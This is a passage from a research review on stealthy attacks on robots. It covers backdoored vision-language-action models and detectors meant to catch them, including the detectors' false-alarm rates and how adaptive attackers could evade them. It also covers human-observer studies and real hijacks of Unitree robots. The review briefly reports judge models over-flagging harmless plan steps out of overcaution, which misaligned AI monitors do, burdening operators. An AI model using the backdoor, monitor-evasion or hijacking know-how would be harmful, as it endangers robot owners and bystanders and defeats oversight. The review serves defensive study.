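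| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked episodes | 95 | 5 |
| Normal episodes | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence would take at least about 3,000 normal episodes without a single false alarm. With the 10% rate that Syeda and Elmahallawy chose for Isolation Forest, at most 1% of alarms would be correct, even if the detector caught every attack.

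An alarm that is right 9% of the time is still informative, because it raises the probability of an attack about 90-fold. It is a good reason to run a second check, but hardly enough to shut down a production line. If a second, independent monitor with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the probability of an attack would rise to 90%. Running the same monitor again on the same scene would add much less, because whatever caused a false alarm the first time would probably cause another.

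If testers deliberately put the suspected trigger in half the runs, and it was in fact the trigger, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

### Checking a plan step by step

Some robots use a language model to write a plan, such as walking to the kitchen and picking up a glass, before they move. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to judge whether such a plan is harmful. PROTEA first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the description of the room. The judge then examines each action in turn, together with the actions before it and the current state of the room. If the judge finds the action harmless, a language model works out how it would change the room, and the judge moves on to the next action. If the judge finds the action harmful, the robot stops.

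The step-by-step method is meant for plans in which no single action looks dangerous. In one example, the robot pours detergent into a glass, puts the detergent away, and later pours the contents of the glass into a coffee maker. A judge has to keep track of what is in the glass to detect the danger.

To test PROTEA, Altaweel and colleagues built HarmPlan, a dataset based on 750 harmless household plans from a simulator. They wrote 91 harmful behaviours, such as putting paper on a stove and switching it on, and inserted them into the plans. The harmful actions were consecutive in the easy cases, separated by 2 to 4 harmless actions in the medium cases, and separated by 5 or more in the hard cases. Stealth has a definite meaning here because the dataset specifies the observer and varies how far apart the harmful actions are. Three of the judge models missed more attacks as the gaps grew.

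The published results give precision, the share of flagged plans that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful plans that the judge flags. Calculating a false alarm rate from these figures also requires the share of plans in the dataset that are harmless. The last two columns below show what the published figures would imply if half the plans were harmless.

| Judge model and method | Precision | Recall | Implied false alarm rate | Implied accuracy |
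|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole plan at once | 90% | 94% | 10% | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini, PROTEA | 81% | 92% | 22% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, whole plan at once | 96% | 86% | 3% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, PROTEA | 75% | 86% | 28% | 79% |
| Grok-3-mini, whole plan at once | 93% | 96% | 7% | 94% |
| Grok-3-mini, PROTEA | 69% | 95% | 43% | 76% |

With step-by-step checking, these three models caught no more harmful plans and raised far more false alarms. Altaweel and colleagues attribute this to overcautious reasoning, such as flagging a robot for walking towards a bin or turning on a second light. The number of checks probably contributes too, because a judge that checks 20 steps has 20 chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged just under 3% of harmless steps, it would reject about 43% of harmless 20-step plans.

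The other three models, LLaMA3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Phi-4, missed between a fifth and a half of harmful plans when they judged each plan as a whole. PROTEA raised their recall substantially, including on the hard plans. It also helped them with the category that judges missed most often, in which the robot throws away valuables such as keys or a phone. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may judge better.

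Even the best precision in the table would be much lower at a realistic rate of attack. If 1 plan in 1,000 were harmful, a judge with GPT-OSS-120B's error rates on whole plans would be right in about 2.5% of its alarms, not 96%. PROTEA also assumes that the description of the room is accurate, and it examines only the plan, so it would not detect an arm dropping the bowl beside the plate when the plan says to put it on the plate.

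### Detectors that look inside the model

A VLA usually produces movements without a written plan, so the newest detectors examine the model's internal calculations instead. Fu and colleagues built TrustVLA around a pattern they found in models backdoored with BadVLA and INFUSE. The model's uncertainty normally varies across the scene, but it becomes unusually uniform when the trigger is present. TrustVLA computes a score based on this pattern, learns the score's normal range from a few clean episodes, and raises an alarm when the score leaves that range.

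After an alarm, TrustVLA looks for the cause by covering small parts of the image one at a time. If covering one part brings the score back to normal, it paints over that part and lets the robot continue. In the LIBERO tests, this raised the success rate with BadVLA's trigger present from zero to between 84 and 98%. On a physical arm, a purple block used as the trigger had cut success on two tasks to 1 run in 30. With TrustVLA, the arm succeeded in 15 and 24 runs out of 30, close to the 17 and 28 with no trigger.

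TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 BadVLA episodes, again with no false alarms in 2,000 normal ones. That result is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to 0.15%, so if 1 episode in 1,000 were attacked, at least 40% of alarms would be correct. But the false alarm rate depends on how much clean data the detector learns from. In a separate test on individual samples, it was 17% with 5 clean samples and 2.5% with 40.

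These results come from two attacks with visible triggers, in the same groups of tasks used to calibrate the detector. *TMT* (2026) presents a rival detector and compares it with TrustVLA and nine others under harder conditions. The detectors were trained on normal runs of three LIBERO tasks, then tested on attacks in seven unseen tasks. TMT and TrustVLA both detected every BadVLA episode and raised false alarms in 0.6% of normal episodes.

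The other two attacks were DropVLA, which opens the gripper, and GoBA, in which an object in the scene makes the robot pursue a different goal. In a GoBA demonstration, a physical arm was told to put a carrot in a pot, but with an aubergine on the table, the arm picked up a knife and moved it to the middle of the workspace. Two of the detectors in the table, LogpZO and FIPER, were originally meant to predict a robot's ordinary failures. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate.

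| Detector | GoBA, new tasks | GoBA, familiar tasks | DropVLA, new tasks | DropVLA, familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 83%; 9% | 95%; 0.6% | 74%; 0% | 100%; 1% |
| TrustVLA | 18%; 51% | 19%; 22% | 0.4%; 0.4% | 10%; 22% |
| LogpZO | 0.3%; 41% | 99.6%; 12% | 10%; 40% | 94%; 20% |
| FIPER | 5%; 1% | 70%; 4% | 26%; 0% | 100%; 7% |

On new tasks, TrustVLA flagged normal runs more often than GoBA runs, so it did worse than chance at telling them apart. GoBA makes the robot carry out a coherent action, such as picking up an object and carrying it, and each movement could belong to a normal task. Part of DropVLA's trigger is a word in the instruction, and TrustVLA does not claim to handle triggers of that kind.

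Detection also depends heavily on whether the task is familiar. LogpZO caught nearly every GoBA episode on familiar tasks and almost none on new ones. It missed the attack on new tasks because it couldn't distinguish an attack from an unfamiliar job, not because the attack was subtler. An attack that the owner's monitor would catch today might therefore go undetected after the robot is given new work.

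*TMT* uses two checks. The first compares the model's representation of the input with those from normal runs. The second predicts how the representation should change between two neighbouring layers of the model and measures the error. On new tasks, the second check caught 83% of GoBA episodes, while the first caught 0.6%. But TMT chooses which layers to watch only after it has flagged a suspicious run on a familiar task. Its results on new tasks therefore apply to a robot on which it has already encountered the backdoor, and don't show how well it would perform if the trigger first appeared during an unfamiliar task.

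An alarm can also come too late. On new tasks, TMT flagged DropVLA an average of 5.7 model queries after the trigger appeared, while FIPER took 49. Each query produces an action chunk, so the gripper could have dropped its load several chunks before TMT's alarm. For GoBA, TMT's average delay was less than one query, which might be soon enough to stop the arm before it reached the knife.

In GoBA tests on a physical arm, TMT detected every attack and raised no false alarms in 60 normal runs. RND, a much simpler method that uses only the robot's own state, did equally well. RND had failed almost completely on new tasks in simulation, so the physical test may have been easy. With only 60 normal runs, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 5%.

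### Attackers who know the monitor

A detection rate measured on existing attacks shows how well a monitor catches attackers who weren't trying to evade it. In theoretical work such as that on illusory attacks, the attacker designs the attack around the detector, and the detection rate can then fall to the false alarm rate. A robot monitor needs to be tested against attacks designed to evade it before anyone can say how it would perform against a capable attacker.

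Fu and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. They retrained a BadVLA model with a penalty for internal signals that differed from normal ones, to make the trigger harder for TrustVLA to detect. They tested two penalty strengths, with 50 triggered episodes each. TrustVLA caught all 100 triggered episodes and raised no false alarms in 100 normal ones, and the attack still worked when TrustVLA was off. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one evasion method, one attack and one group of tasks. An attacker could try many others, and Fu and colleagues do not claim that TrustVLA is robust against adaptive attackers.

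No one has tested PROTEA or TMT against an attacker who knew about it. The attacks used to test TMT all predate it. The hard plans in HarmPlan roughly suggest how such an attacker might act against PROTEA, since they spread out the harmful steps, but they weren't written to exploit a particular judge's weaknesses.

Syeda and Elmahallawy measured low detection rates in a test that favored the attacker, because only the attacker adapted. They chose the strength of their image trigger partly because Isolation Forest flagged it least at that level, and they kept the detector's settings fixed. A defender who knew of the attack could have given the detector all 50 movements in the chunk, or compared groups of predictions instead of single ones.

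### Three failures in a row

An operator who records failures may not need a special detector to notice a backdoor. In Xu and colleagues' tests of SilentDrift, the backdoored VLA-Adapter failed 4.7% of tasks without the trigger and, by their formula, about 93.5% with it, so failure was about 20 times more likely with the trigger.

One failure is weak evidence of an attack, since even a sound robot fails about once in 21 attempts. Three failures in a row whenever a particular red mug is on the table are much stronger evidence. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three is about 1 in 9,600 when the mug has no effect and 82% when it is the trigger, which is nearly 8,000 times higher. An operator who had put the chance that the mug was the trigger at 1 in 1,000 should now put it at about 89%, even if every miss was smooth and looked like an ordinary mistake.

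The independence assumption matters because a loose joint or a badly placed camera could also make the robot fail three times in a row. The operator can check for such a fault by removing the mug and trying again. If the robot succeeds without the mug and fails when the mug is put back, a general fault is unlikely. The mug could still be causing the failures innocently, such as through a reflection that confuses the camera.

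It also matters whether the operator suspected the mug beforehand. Over 10,000 normal runs, three consecutive failures will happen about once by chance, and anyone searching the logs afterwards will always find some object that was on the table each time. New runs with and without that object are a better test than the failures that drew attention to it.

The method works much less well on an unreliable robot. On Zhou and colleagues' physical arm, the backdoored model failed 72% of tasks without the trigger and 95% with it, so the trigger made failure only 1.3 times as likely. Three failures in a row would barely change the odds. The operator would need about 33 in a row to get evidence as strong as three failures give in the SilentDrift example.

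## Tests with human observers

When a robot arm puts the bowl down beside the plate, a person watching may notice something odd, suspect an attack, and press the stop button. Each reaction can happen without the next. A visitor may suspect an attack but do nothing because the robot belongs to someone else. An operator may also stop an arm that is about to hit a lamp without suspecting an attack. Suspicion and the stop button are the greatest risks to an attacker, since an operator who is only puzzled will probably keep the robot running.

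Researchers have recorded some of these reactions in experiments that used simulated machines, pictures of roads and cars, a driving simulator, a decoy robot and a surgical robot. None of the experiments used a VLA, so their results apply to the bowl task only by analogy.

### Short videos of a pendulum and a pole

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested whether people could detect illusory attacks, which falsify what an agent observes but keep the whole sequence of observations plausible. They recruited ten graduate students who did not know the purpose of the study. Each student watched a normal video of the pendulum and one of CartPole, a pole on a cart, and then, working alone, marked each of 42 clips "correct" or "false". "False" meant that the system in the clip differed from the one in the introductory video. Franzmeyer and colleagues chose this wording to avoid suggesting an attack, so a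 "false" mark shows only that the student thought something looked different.

The table gives the share of clips that the students marked false. SA-MDP is the established attack from the detector tests. MNP is another, which works on CartPole but not on the pendulum.

| Clips | Pendulum | CartPole | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| ε-illusory attack | 37.0% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
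| SA-MDP | 96.3% | 66.7% | 81.4% |
| MNP | – | 83.3% | – |

The students marked about a third of the illusory clips false, and about a third of the normal clips, so these marks are not evidence that they detected the attack. The two older attacks were clearly noticeable.

Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that the students could not distinguish illusory attacks from normal operation. Their statistical test shows only that the answers did not clearly differ between the two. If we treat all the answers as independent, the true rate for illusory clips could be between 14 percentage points below and 11 points above the rate for normal clips.

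Each published rate for a single task matches a whole number of answers out of 54, which would be six clips for each of nine people, so one student's answers may be missing. The stated standard deviation for each rate is about a third of the rate, such as 32.1 points for the 96.3%. Real variation between people would not follow that pattern, so the standard deviations are a poor guide to how certain the results are.

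The pendulum clips lasted 100 frames and the CartPole clips only 10, or 0.4 seconds at 25 frames per second. The students caught SA-MDP much more often in the longer clips, although the two tasks differ in other ways. Longer clips might also have helped them detect the ε-illusory attacks, which can leave a little evidence that builds up.

This test is closest to the situation of an operator in another room who sees only a video feed that the attacker has altered. But the students only had to compare clips, while an operator usually has other work.

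### Hidden messages and a decoy robot

An attack can leak data without disturbing the robot's task. In *Robot Steganography*, Cooney, Järpe and Vinel (2021) tested similar hidden communication for a benign purpose, which was to let robots warn people of a danger without alerting whoever was causing it. Twenty staff and students from a university's school of information technology watched two pairs of online videos of Baxter, a two-armed robot, and had to choose which video in each pair contained a hidden message.

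In one pair, the robot opened and closed a gripper to spell "SOS" in Morse code while it appeared to be vacuuming. Its other arm blocked the camera's view of the gripper, and the vacuum cleaner's noise covered the clicks. In the other pair, pauses of 100 and 200 milliseconds in the robot's speech carried the same message. The robot's image, motion and sound files contained further messages that only a computer could read.

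Participants chose correctly 11 times out of 20 for movement and 10 out of 20 for speech, about as often as by guessing. Ten of the 13 people who left comments reported no obvious difference. The other three mentioned nodding, colour changes, pauses and blinking. Cooney and colleagues could not clearly connect these cues with the messages, although pauses did carry one of the messages.

Participants had to pick one video from each pair, so a general tendency to be suspicious could not raise their scores, as it can when people judge clips one at a time. But 21 correct answers out of 40 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 68%, which people would reach if 36% of them spotted the message and the rest guessed.

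The camera also stood where the message was hardest to see. From the robot's other side, where the recipient would stand, the gripper was in plain view. The result therefore applies to one observer in one position, and an attacker using this method would need to know where everyone in the room was.

*On Evaluating the Effectiveness of the HoneyBot* (Irvene, Formby and Beyah, 2019) describes a robot that reverses the usual roles by helping its owner deceive the intruder. The HoneyBot is a honeypot, a decoy that lets an intruder believe an attack is working while the owner records it. The small wheeled robot executes safe commands but only simulates dangerous ones, sending back fake sensor readings as if it had carried them out.

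Forty people steered the robot through a maze from a web page with a map and readings from five sensors. They thought they were helping to test its navigation. Finishing within the 60-second limit would double their $5 payment, but this was possible only by taking shortcuts marked with danger signs. The real maze had walls at those points. When someone took a shortcut, the robot stopped, but the map and sensor panel still showed it moving.

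Irvene and colleagues conclude that people could not tell the simulated readings from real ones, but they asked participants how accurate the readings had seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5, not whether they were real. The 40 participants gave an average score of 3.58 for the whole run, and the 14 who took a shortcut gave an average of 3.86 for the part after it. Those 14 are among the 40, so the two averages don't come from separate groups. Most of the 40 saw only real readings, yet 18 of them gave a score of 3 or less, so a low score evidently did not mean that someone suspected a fake.

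Irvene and colleagues could have tested the conclusion directly by building real openings behind half of the danger signs and asking everyone afterwards whether the robot had really driven through. They advise taking the result "with a grain of salt" because the sample was small and the data were self-reported.

The experiment resembles an attack on a working robot in which a remote operator receives false sensor data. But participants had only 60 seconds to get through the maze, which left little time to check the sensor panel, and they had no other view of the robot to compare with the panel.

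### How natural an attack looks

Researchers who design an attack often judge for themselves whether it looks natural, as Wang and colleagues did with TrojanRobot's trigger objects. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks and found 20 that claimed their attacks were natural or stealthy. Eleven of the 20 contained no experiment to support the claim. Five tested it with people, using very different methods.

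Li, Zhang and colleagues then used the same test to evaluate five attacks that put misleading patterns on cars. They recruited 126 people on a campus, with an average age of 22, to rate simulated street scenes. The car in each scene was plain, had a harmless paint design, or carried one of the attack patterns. Participants looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while a device tracked their gaze, then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. Each person rated 320 images, so each of the 2,688 images received about 15 ratings.

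Plain cars averaged 3.93 out of 5 for naturalness, and the most natural-looking attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77. AdvCam and DAS, whose designers had claimed they looked more natural than other attacks, scored lower than MeshAdv. The plain cars fell well short of 5, perhaps because the scenes came from a simulator, so an attack's score means little without a score for normal images from the same source.

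The ratings also depended on the distance, angle and lighting at which people saw the car. Changing these conditions improved naturalness by up to 35% and could reverse the ranking of two attacks. UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but less natural at 10 metres. Researchers who photograph a trigger from a single position can therefore overstate how natural it looks without meaning to. A test of the red mug would need pictures from the operator's chair, the doorway and anywhere else people usually stand.

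People gave lower ratings to attacks when their gaze concentrated on one area or stayed on the car. Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker could exploit this with patterns that direct the eye elsewhere. The correlation doesn't establish that this would work, because an unnatural pattern may itself attract attention. DAS is designed to evade human attention, but participants looked at it much as they looked at the other attacks.

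People may also rate a car as unnatural without suspecting an attack. The AdvCam pattern in these tests used a picture of Pikachu. A car covered in Pikachu looks unusual, but a pedestrian would probably assume the owner liked cartoons. The participants knew they had to judge naturalness, so they probably examined the cars more critically than a pedestrian would.

### Drivers who could take over

The work-in-progress paper *WIP* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) asked people what they would do about an attack instead of how it looked. The attack, which the same group introduced in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, targets cars that automatically stay centred in their lane. The attacker lays a patch that resembles an ordinary road repair. The patch's dirt-like pattern makes the car steer out of its lane.

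A hundred online participants, all with driving experience, imagined sitting in such a car. They saw still images from the driver's seat at five points, from 3 seconds to 1 second before the attack would succeed, and decided each time whether to take over the steering. Sato and colleagues told them the survey was about road surfaces, without mentioning security. For comparison, participants also saw a patch without the dirt pattern.

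With the two less conspicuous versions of the pattern, fewer than 15% of participants would have taken over at 3 or 2.5 seconds. A similar number would have taken over with the clean patch, so people were probably reacting to the patch itself rather than the dirt on it. With the most conspicuous version, the share was below 20% at those two points and below 25% at 1 second. Sato and colleagues take 2.5 seconds as a driver's average reaction time, so a decision at 1 second would usually come too late.

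With 100 participants, a rate of 15% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the survey could have missed a modest effect of the dirt. Sato and colleagues also excluded anyone who would take over on the same road without a patch. This removed people who answered at random, but probably some cautious drivers too.

The images show the road before the car starts to swerve, so the survey tests input stealth. A real driver would also feel the car turn, but might not have time to respond. Sato and colleagues fed false lane data to the steering system of a real car, which hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten trials. The car's collision warning sounded in five of those trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.

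Another driving experiment, which used forged GPS positions, recorded all three reactions. The researchers told 20 people in the United States and 20 in China that the study was testing the usability of driving software. Participants delivered packages in a simulation of Budapest, a city they did not know, following a navigation app that received the forged positions. The app sent them to the wrong destination along a motorway, although the correct route used only local roads. The researchers asked them to think aloud and let them make the trip up to four times, starting on a rainy night and ending on a clear day.

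Almost everyone noticed the phone lose its GPS signal for about 30 seconds as the attack began, but they kept driving. Only two of the 40 participants recognised the attack. One was on a motorway beside a petrol station when he saw that the app showed a local road and no petrol station. The other 38 followed the directions to the wrong place on all four trips. In interviews afterwards, 95% of participants said they had experienced GPS faults before.

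An attack can therefore be very noticeable and still go unrecognised if people are used to a similar fault. But the experiment had no trips without an attack, so we don't know how many people would have called an ordinary fault an attack. Two out of 40 is also compatible with a true recognition rate between 1 and 17%. One participant pointed out that people can drive more recklessly in a simulator because nothing happens if they crash.

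### An operator at the controls

People who steer a robot know which movements they asked for, so they should notice interference sooner than an onlooker. Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, interfered with the connection between a control console and the Raven II, a surgical robot used in research. Twenty engineering and computer science students used the robot to move rubber blocks across a pegboard.

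When the attacking computer shuffled the order of the commands, the robot skipped those that arrived out of sequence, and its arms moved in jerks that participants noticed immediately. Randomly dropping 55% of the commands left the robot usable but made it hard to grasp anything, and dropping 90% made it almost unusable. With random delays of 100 to 500 milliseconds, three participants took between 154 and 361 seconds to complete a task that took them 33 to 65 seconds without delays.

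These results measure disruption, and an operator who notices it may still not suspect an attack, because long-distance connections also delay and lose commands when nobody is interfering. A surgeon who sees the arms jerk could blame the network, as the drivers blamed their GPS. But the surgeon would have good reason to stop operating, whatever the cause, because a jerking instrument can injure the patient.

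Bonaci and colleagues expect attacks that falsify the robot's video or touch feedback to be harder to detect. The robot still carries out the surgeon's commands as intended, but those commands may harm the patient because the surgeon is responding to false feedback. Bonaci and colleagues infer this difficulty from how the attacks work rather than from measured detection rates. The inference is plausible because the surgeon can no longer compare the commanded movement with an accurate view of the result.

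### Building a fair test

Testing Xu and colleagues' claim that people cannot see SilentDrift's effect would need a different kind of experiment. For the bowl task, observers should see normal successes, the robot's ordinary misses and misses caused by the attack, in random order. Neither the observers nor the person running the session should know which runs are which. The researchers should record all the runs with the same camera and lighting, so that observers can't identify the attacked runs from differences in the recordings.

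The table gives invented results for such a test on a smooth attack and a jerky one. Each cell gives the share of observers who had that reaction.

| Run | Noticed something odd | Suspected an attack | Pressed stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal success | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Ordinary miss | 90% | 5% | 20% |
| Smooth attack | 92% | 6% | 21% |
| Jerky attack | 97% | 30% | 65% |

Nearly all observers notice the smooth attack in this example, but they treat it almost exactly like an ordinary miss, so it has behavioural stealth. Researchers who compared it only with successes would report 92% against 4% and conclude that the attack was obvious. If they asked only about the jerky attack, they would not know that 5% of observers suspect an attack even after an ordinary miss.

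The order of the questions affects the answers, because asking directly whether someone attacked the robot makes people think of attacks. Researchers should therefore first record whether and when the observer presses stop, then ask what happened, then what might have caused it, and mention attacks only at the end.

Observers also need a real task, such as supervising the robot while they pack the finished goods. Pressing stop should have consequences for them, as it would in a factory, and so should letting a failure through. In a survey, people lose nothing by saying they would take over a car, and students who only watch clips can give small differences their full attention.

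Warnings change the results too. Cooney and colleagues told participants to look for a hidden message, while Franzmeyer and colleagues didn't mention attacks to theirs. Both kinds of test are useful because unwarned observers resemble staff on an ordinary day, while warned observers resemble an operator who has just heard that someone may have tampered with the robot. If warned observers with a good view still can't tell the runs apart, that is much stronger evidence of stealth.

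A warning can raise the detection rate simply because people become readier to call anything suspicious. Psychologists separate this readiness from the ability to tell two things apart with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. A d′ of zero means the observer cannot tell attacked runs from normal ones. Suppose unwarned observers detect 60% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate, and warned observers detect 89% with a 25% false alarm rate. Both groups have a d′ of about 1.9, so the warning has made people more suspicious but no better at recognising attacks. In the trial by Franzmeyer and colleagues, d′ was about 1.3 for SA-MDP and −0.05 for the illusory attacks.

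The share of attacked runs also affects the results, because people who expect an attack in every second clip will look harder than operators who might encounter one in a thousand runs. A realistic test would show each observer many normal runs before a single attacked one, but the sessions would be long and each person would give only one useful answer.

### How many observers

If none of 20 observers notices an attack, the true rate of noticing could still be as high as about 14%. At that rate, each person has an 86% chance of missing the attack, so the chance that all 20 miss it is 0.86^20, or about 5%. The table gives the highest plausible rate, by the same 5% standard, when nobody notices.

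| Observers, none of whom notices | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Comparing two rates takes more people. To have an 80% chance of finding the difference between a 30% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 60 people per group. If the detection rate is only 15%, they need nearly 700 per group.

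Showing each person more clips adds limited information, because some people are generally more suspicious than others. If ten people each judge ten clips and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.3, the 100 answers are worth only about 27 independent ones. An unwarned test needs even more people, since anyone who has answered a question about attacks is no longer unwarned. Online surveys make it easier to find enough people, but participants then judge pictures or videos on a screen instead of a robot in the room.

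A low rate of noticing can still matter to an attacker who has to repeat the attack. Suppose each attacked run has one new observer, who has a 14% chance of noticing the attack. After ten runs, the chance that at least one observer has noticed is about 78%, even though a test with 20 people could have found nobody who did.

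## Evidence from robots and industrial machines in use

There are three kinds of evidence about hidden attacks outside controlled experiments. Security researchers find flaws that an attacker could use. They also stage attacks, usually on their own robots and often before an audience. The third kind, confirmed malicious attacks on someone else's machine, is much rarer, but it's the only one that can show how long a real victim took to notice. None of the cases below involves a backdoor trained into a VLA.

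### A humanoid that reports to its manufacturer

The G1 is a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree Robotics. In September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre reported in *Cybersecurity AI* that a G1 was sending data about itself to two outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator.

An ordinary user could not see any of this. The robot connected to the servers within five seconds of starting up, and reconnected within seconds if the link failed. A network administrator might have noticed the connections, but encryption hid their contents. The researchers read the messages by examining the robot's software and recording the data before it was encrypted. Their recording covers ten minutes on 9 September 2025, so it doesn't show how long the robot had been sending such data.

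The recorded messages contained battery voltages, the torque and temperature of every joint, the robot's orientation, a list of running services and figures on computer load. None of this would reveal a conversation or show a room. The researchers also found that the microphones fed sound into the robot's internal network without any indicator, and that the robot had software for streaming video to the cloud. Their inspection was too limited to confirm that audio or video left the robot, but the summary of a longer report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), lists both among the data the robot transmits.

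The amount of data supports the more cautious version. In ten minutes, the robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server and 27,301 to the other. The main connection averaged about 2.5 kilobits per second, far too little for video. Speech compressed to 16 kilobits per second would have reached that connection's total in about a minute and a half. Both papers also give a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the main server, but at that rate the robot would have sent about 77 megabytes, some 400 times the reported total. The higher figure may be the speed at which individual messages travelled. The robot could still have sent video through another connection or on another day.

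Unitree replied on 29 September 2025. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), the company said that its robots work offline by default and that owners must authorise an internet connection. It said that connected robots send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the local region. Unitree also said it does not collect private or sensitive data without consent, and promised to improve how it manages permissions.

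Joint temperatures and battery voltages could reasonably count as health status, so the recorded messages largely fit the company's account. The disagreement is about whether owners consented, since connecting a robot to the internet does not necessarily mean agreeing to let it send a report every five minutes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that the lack of notice breaches European data protection law.

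This is an undisclosed data flow rather than an attack, because there was no intruder and the robot was running its manufacturer's software. But it shows that a robot can send out data while working normally and showing its user no sign of it, which a spy would also need. An intruder could also use the existing data flow as cover. Mayoral-Vilches points out that stolen data could travel inside ordinary sensor reports. A monitor that had learned to accept regular encrypted messages to the manufacturer would be unlikely to raise an alarm.

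### Ways in that owners could not see

In the same month, Makris and Finisterre published UniPwn, a flaw in Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that these robots receive their Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth. They all used the same built-in encryption keys and did not properly check what they received, so anyone within Bluetooth range could take full control.

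The researchers' published demonstration only restarts the robot. An owner would see the restart but would probably blame a software fault. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker with the same access could instead install a program that sends out data and blocks firmware updates without the user knowing, and that infected robots could infect others nearby. The article reports no case of an attacker doing this.

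The researchers began contacting Unitree on 14 May 2025, according to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* (2025). The company stopped answering in July, and the researchers made the flaw public on 20 September, when it was still not fixed. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. A security advisory, *CVE-2025-35027*, lists exploitation of the flaw as "PoC" (proof of concept), meaning that a working demonstration exists, but this does not confirm malicious use.

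Makris and Finisterre had previously found a hidden way into an older robot dog, the Go1. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) uses "backdoor" in its older sense of a hidden entrance to a computer system, unrelated to model training. Anyone who found the service on the web could see where the dogs were and watch live video from any that were online without logging in. If the owner had kept the default password, an intruder could also control the dog.

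A Go1 robot dog stands and walks as usual while a stranger watches through its camera. The two researchers found the problem while tinkering with their own Go1s and confirmed it by testing each other's. Pandaily reports that Unitree had stopped making the Go1 two years before the company's September 2025 statement, so the problem had probably existed for well over a year when Axios reported it in April 2025.

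It's unclear whether anyone used it maliciously. Unitree said hackers had illegally obtained a management key for an outside service and used it to change data and programs on users' machines. Taken literally, this means intruders got into customers' robots, but Unitree may have been describing the researchers' own tests. According to TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company was responding to what it called claims by "some bloggers". Axios identifies no victims. Makris could not say whether Unitree had intended surveillance or had designed the system carelessly.

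The researchers wrote that whether anyone had abused the service "does not matter in this case". That is reasonable if the question is whether Unitree should have installed it. To judge stealth, however, we would need to know whether anyone abused it. Without that information, the Go1 case shows that owners overlooked a way into the robot, but not whether they would have noticed someone using it.

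Researchers are still finding such flaws. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* reports that Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take over the G1 EDU, one of which starts over Bluetooth. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), Unitree closed one way to reach other owners' robots in July 2026. When Laflamme published his findings on 27 August, no verified firmware release had yet fixed either flaw.

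### A hijacking meant to be seen

An attack at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai, had clearly visible effects. Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai, of the security company Darknavy, took control of a Unitree humanoid with a spoken command and used it to infect other robots, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025). Winsome Marketing's blog post *Chinese Researchers Hack Humanoid Robots With Voice Commands* adds that the second robot was offline and that the researchers made one of the two strike a mannequin on stage.

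*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) gives a better account of what a person near the robot would see. The December 2025 article describes a takeover that Qu carried out for the news outlet Yicai. After about a minute, the light on the humanoid's head turned from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed at Yicai's reporter, swinging its fist.

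The red light and the unresponsive controller would have warned that robot's user before the punch. A new owner might not have known what the light meant, but would almost certainly have noticed that the controller had stopped working. The attack was therefore overt, but it was still hard to stop without a separate emergency switch, because the attackers had bypassed the controller that the user would normally use to stop the robot.

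The Darknavy team showed related attacks at a hacker congress in Hamburg later that month. In a recorded demonstration, they controlled a G1 by radio without its pairing password or any prior physical access, according to heise online's *39C3*. Unitree said that only the next generation of hardware could fix this vulnerability. In another demonstration, a codeword made the robot punch a test dummy. The codeword worked like the trigger in MuTRAP, but the team had altered the robot's control software instead of training the behaviour into a model.

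These researchers chose effects that an audience would understand. heise online reports that one of their attacks also gave access to the video from the robot's head camera, which an intruder could copy while the robot stood still. A punch on stage shows how much control the attackers had, but it is little evidence of how visible an attack would be if the attacker wanted to keep that control for months.

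### Movements that nobody asked for

Some commercial robots make unrequested movements even when nobody has tampered with them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, tested the Unitree G1 and Go2, the AgiBot X2 and the Booster K1. In these robots, a large language model interprets what the user says and writes a response. A smaller program then turns the response into built-in actions, such as a wave or a step forward.

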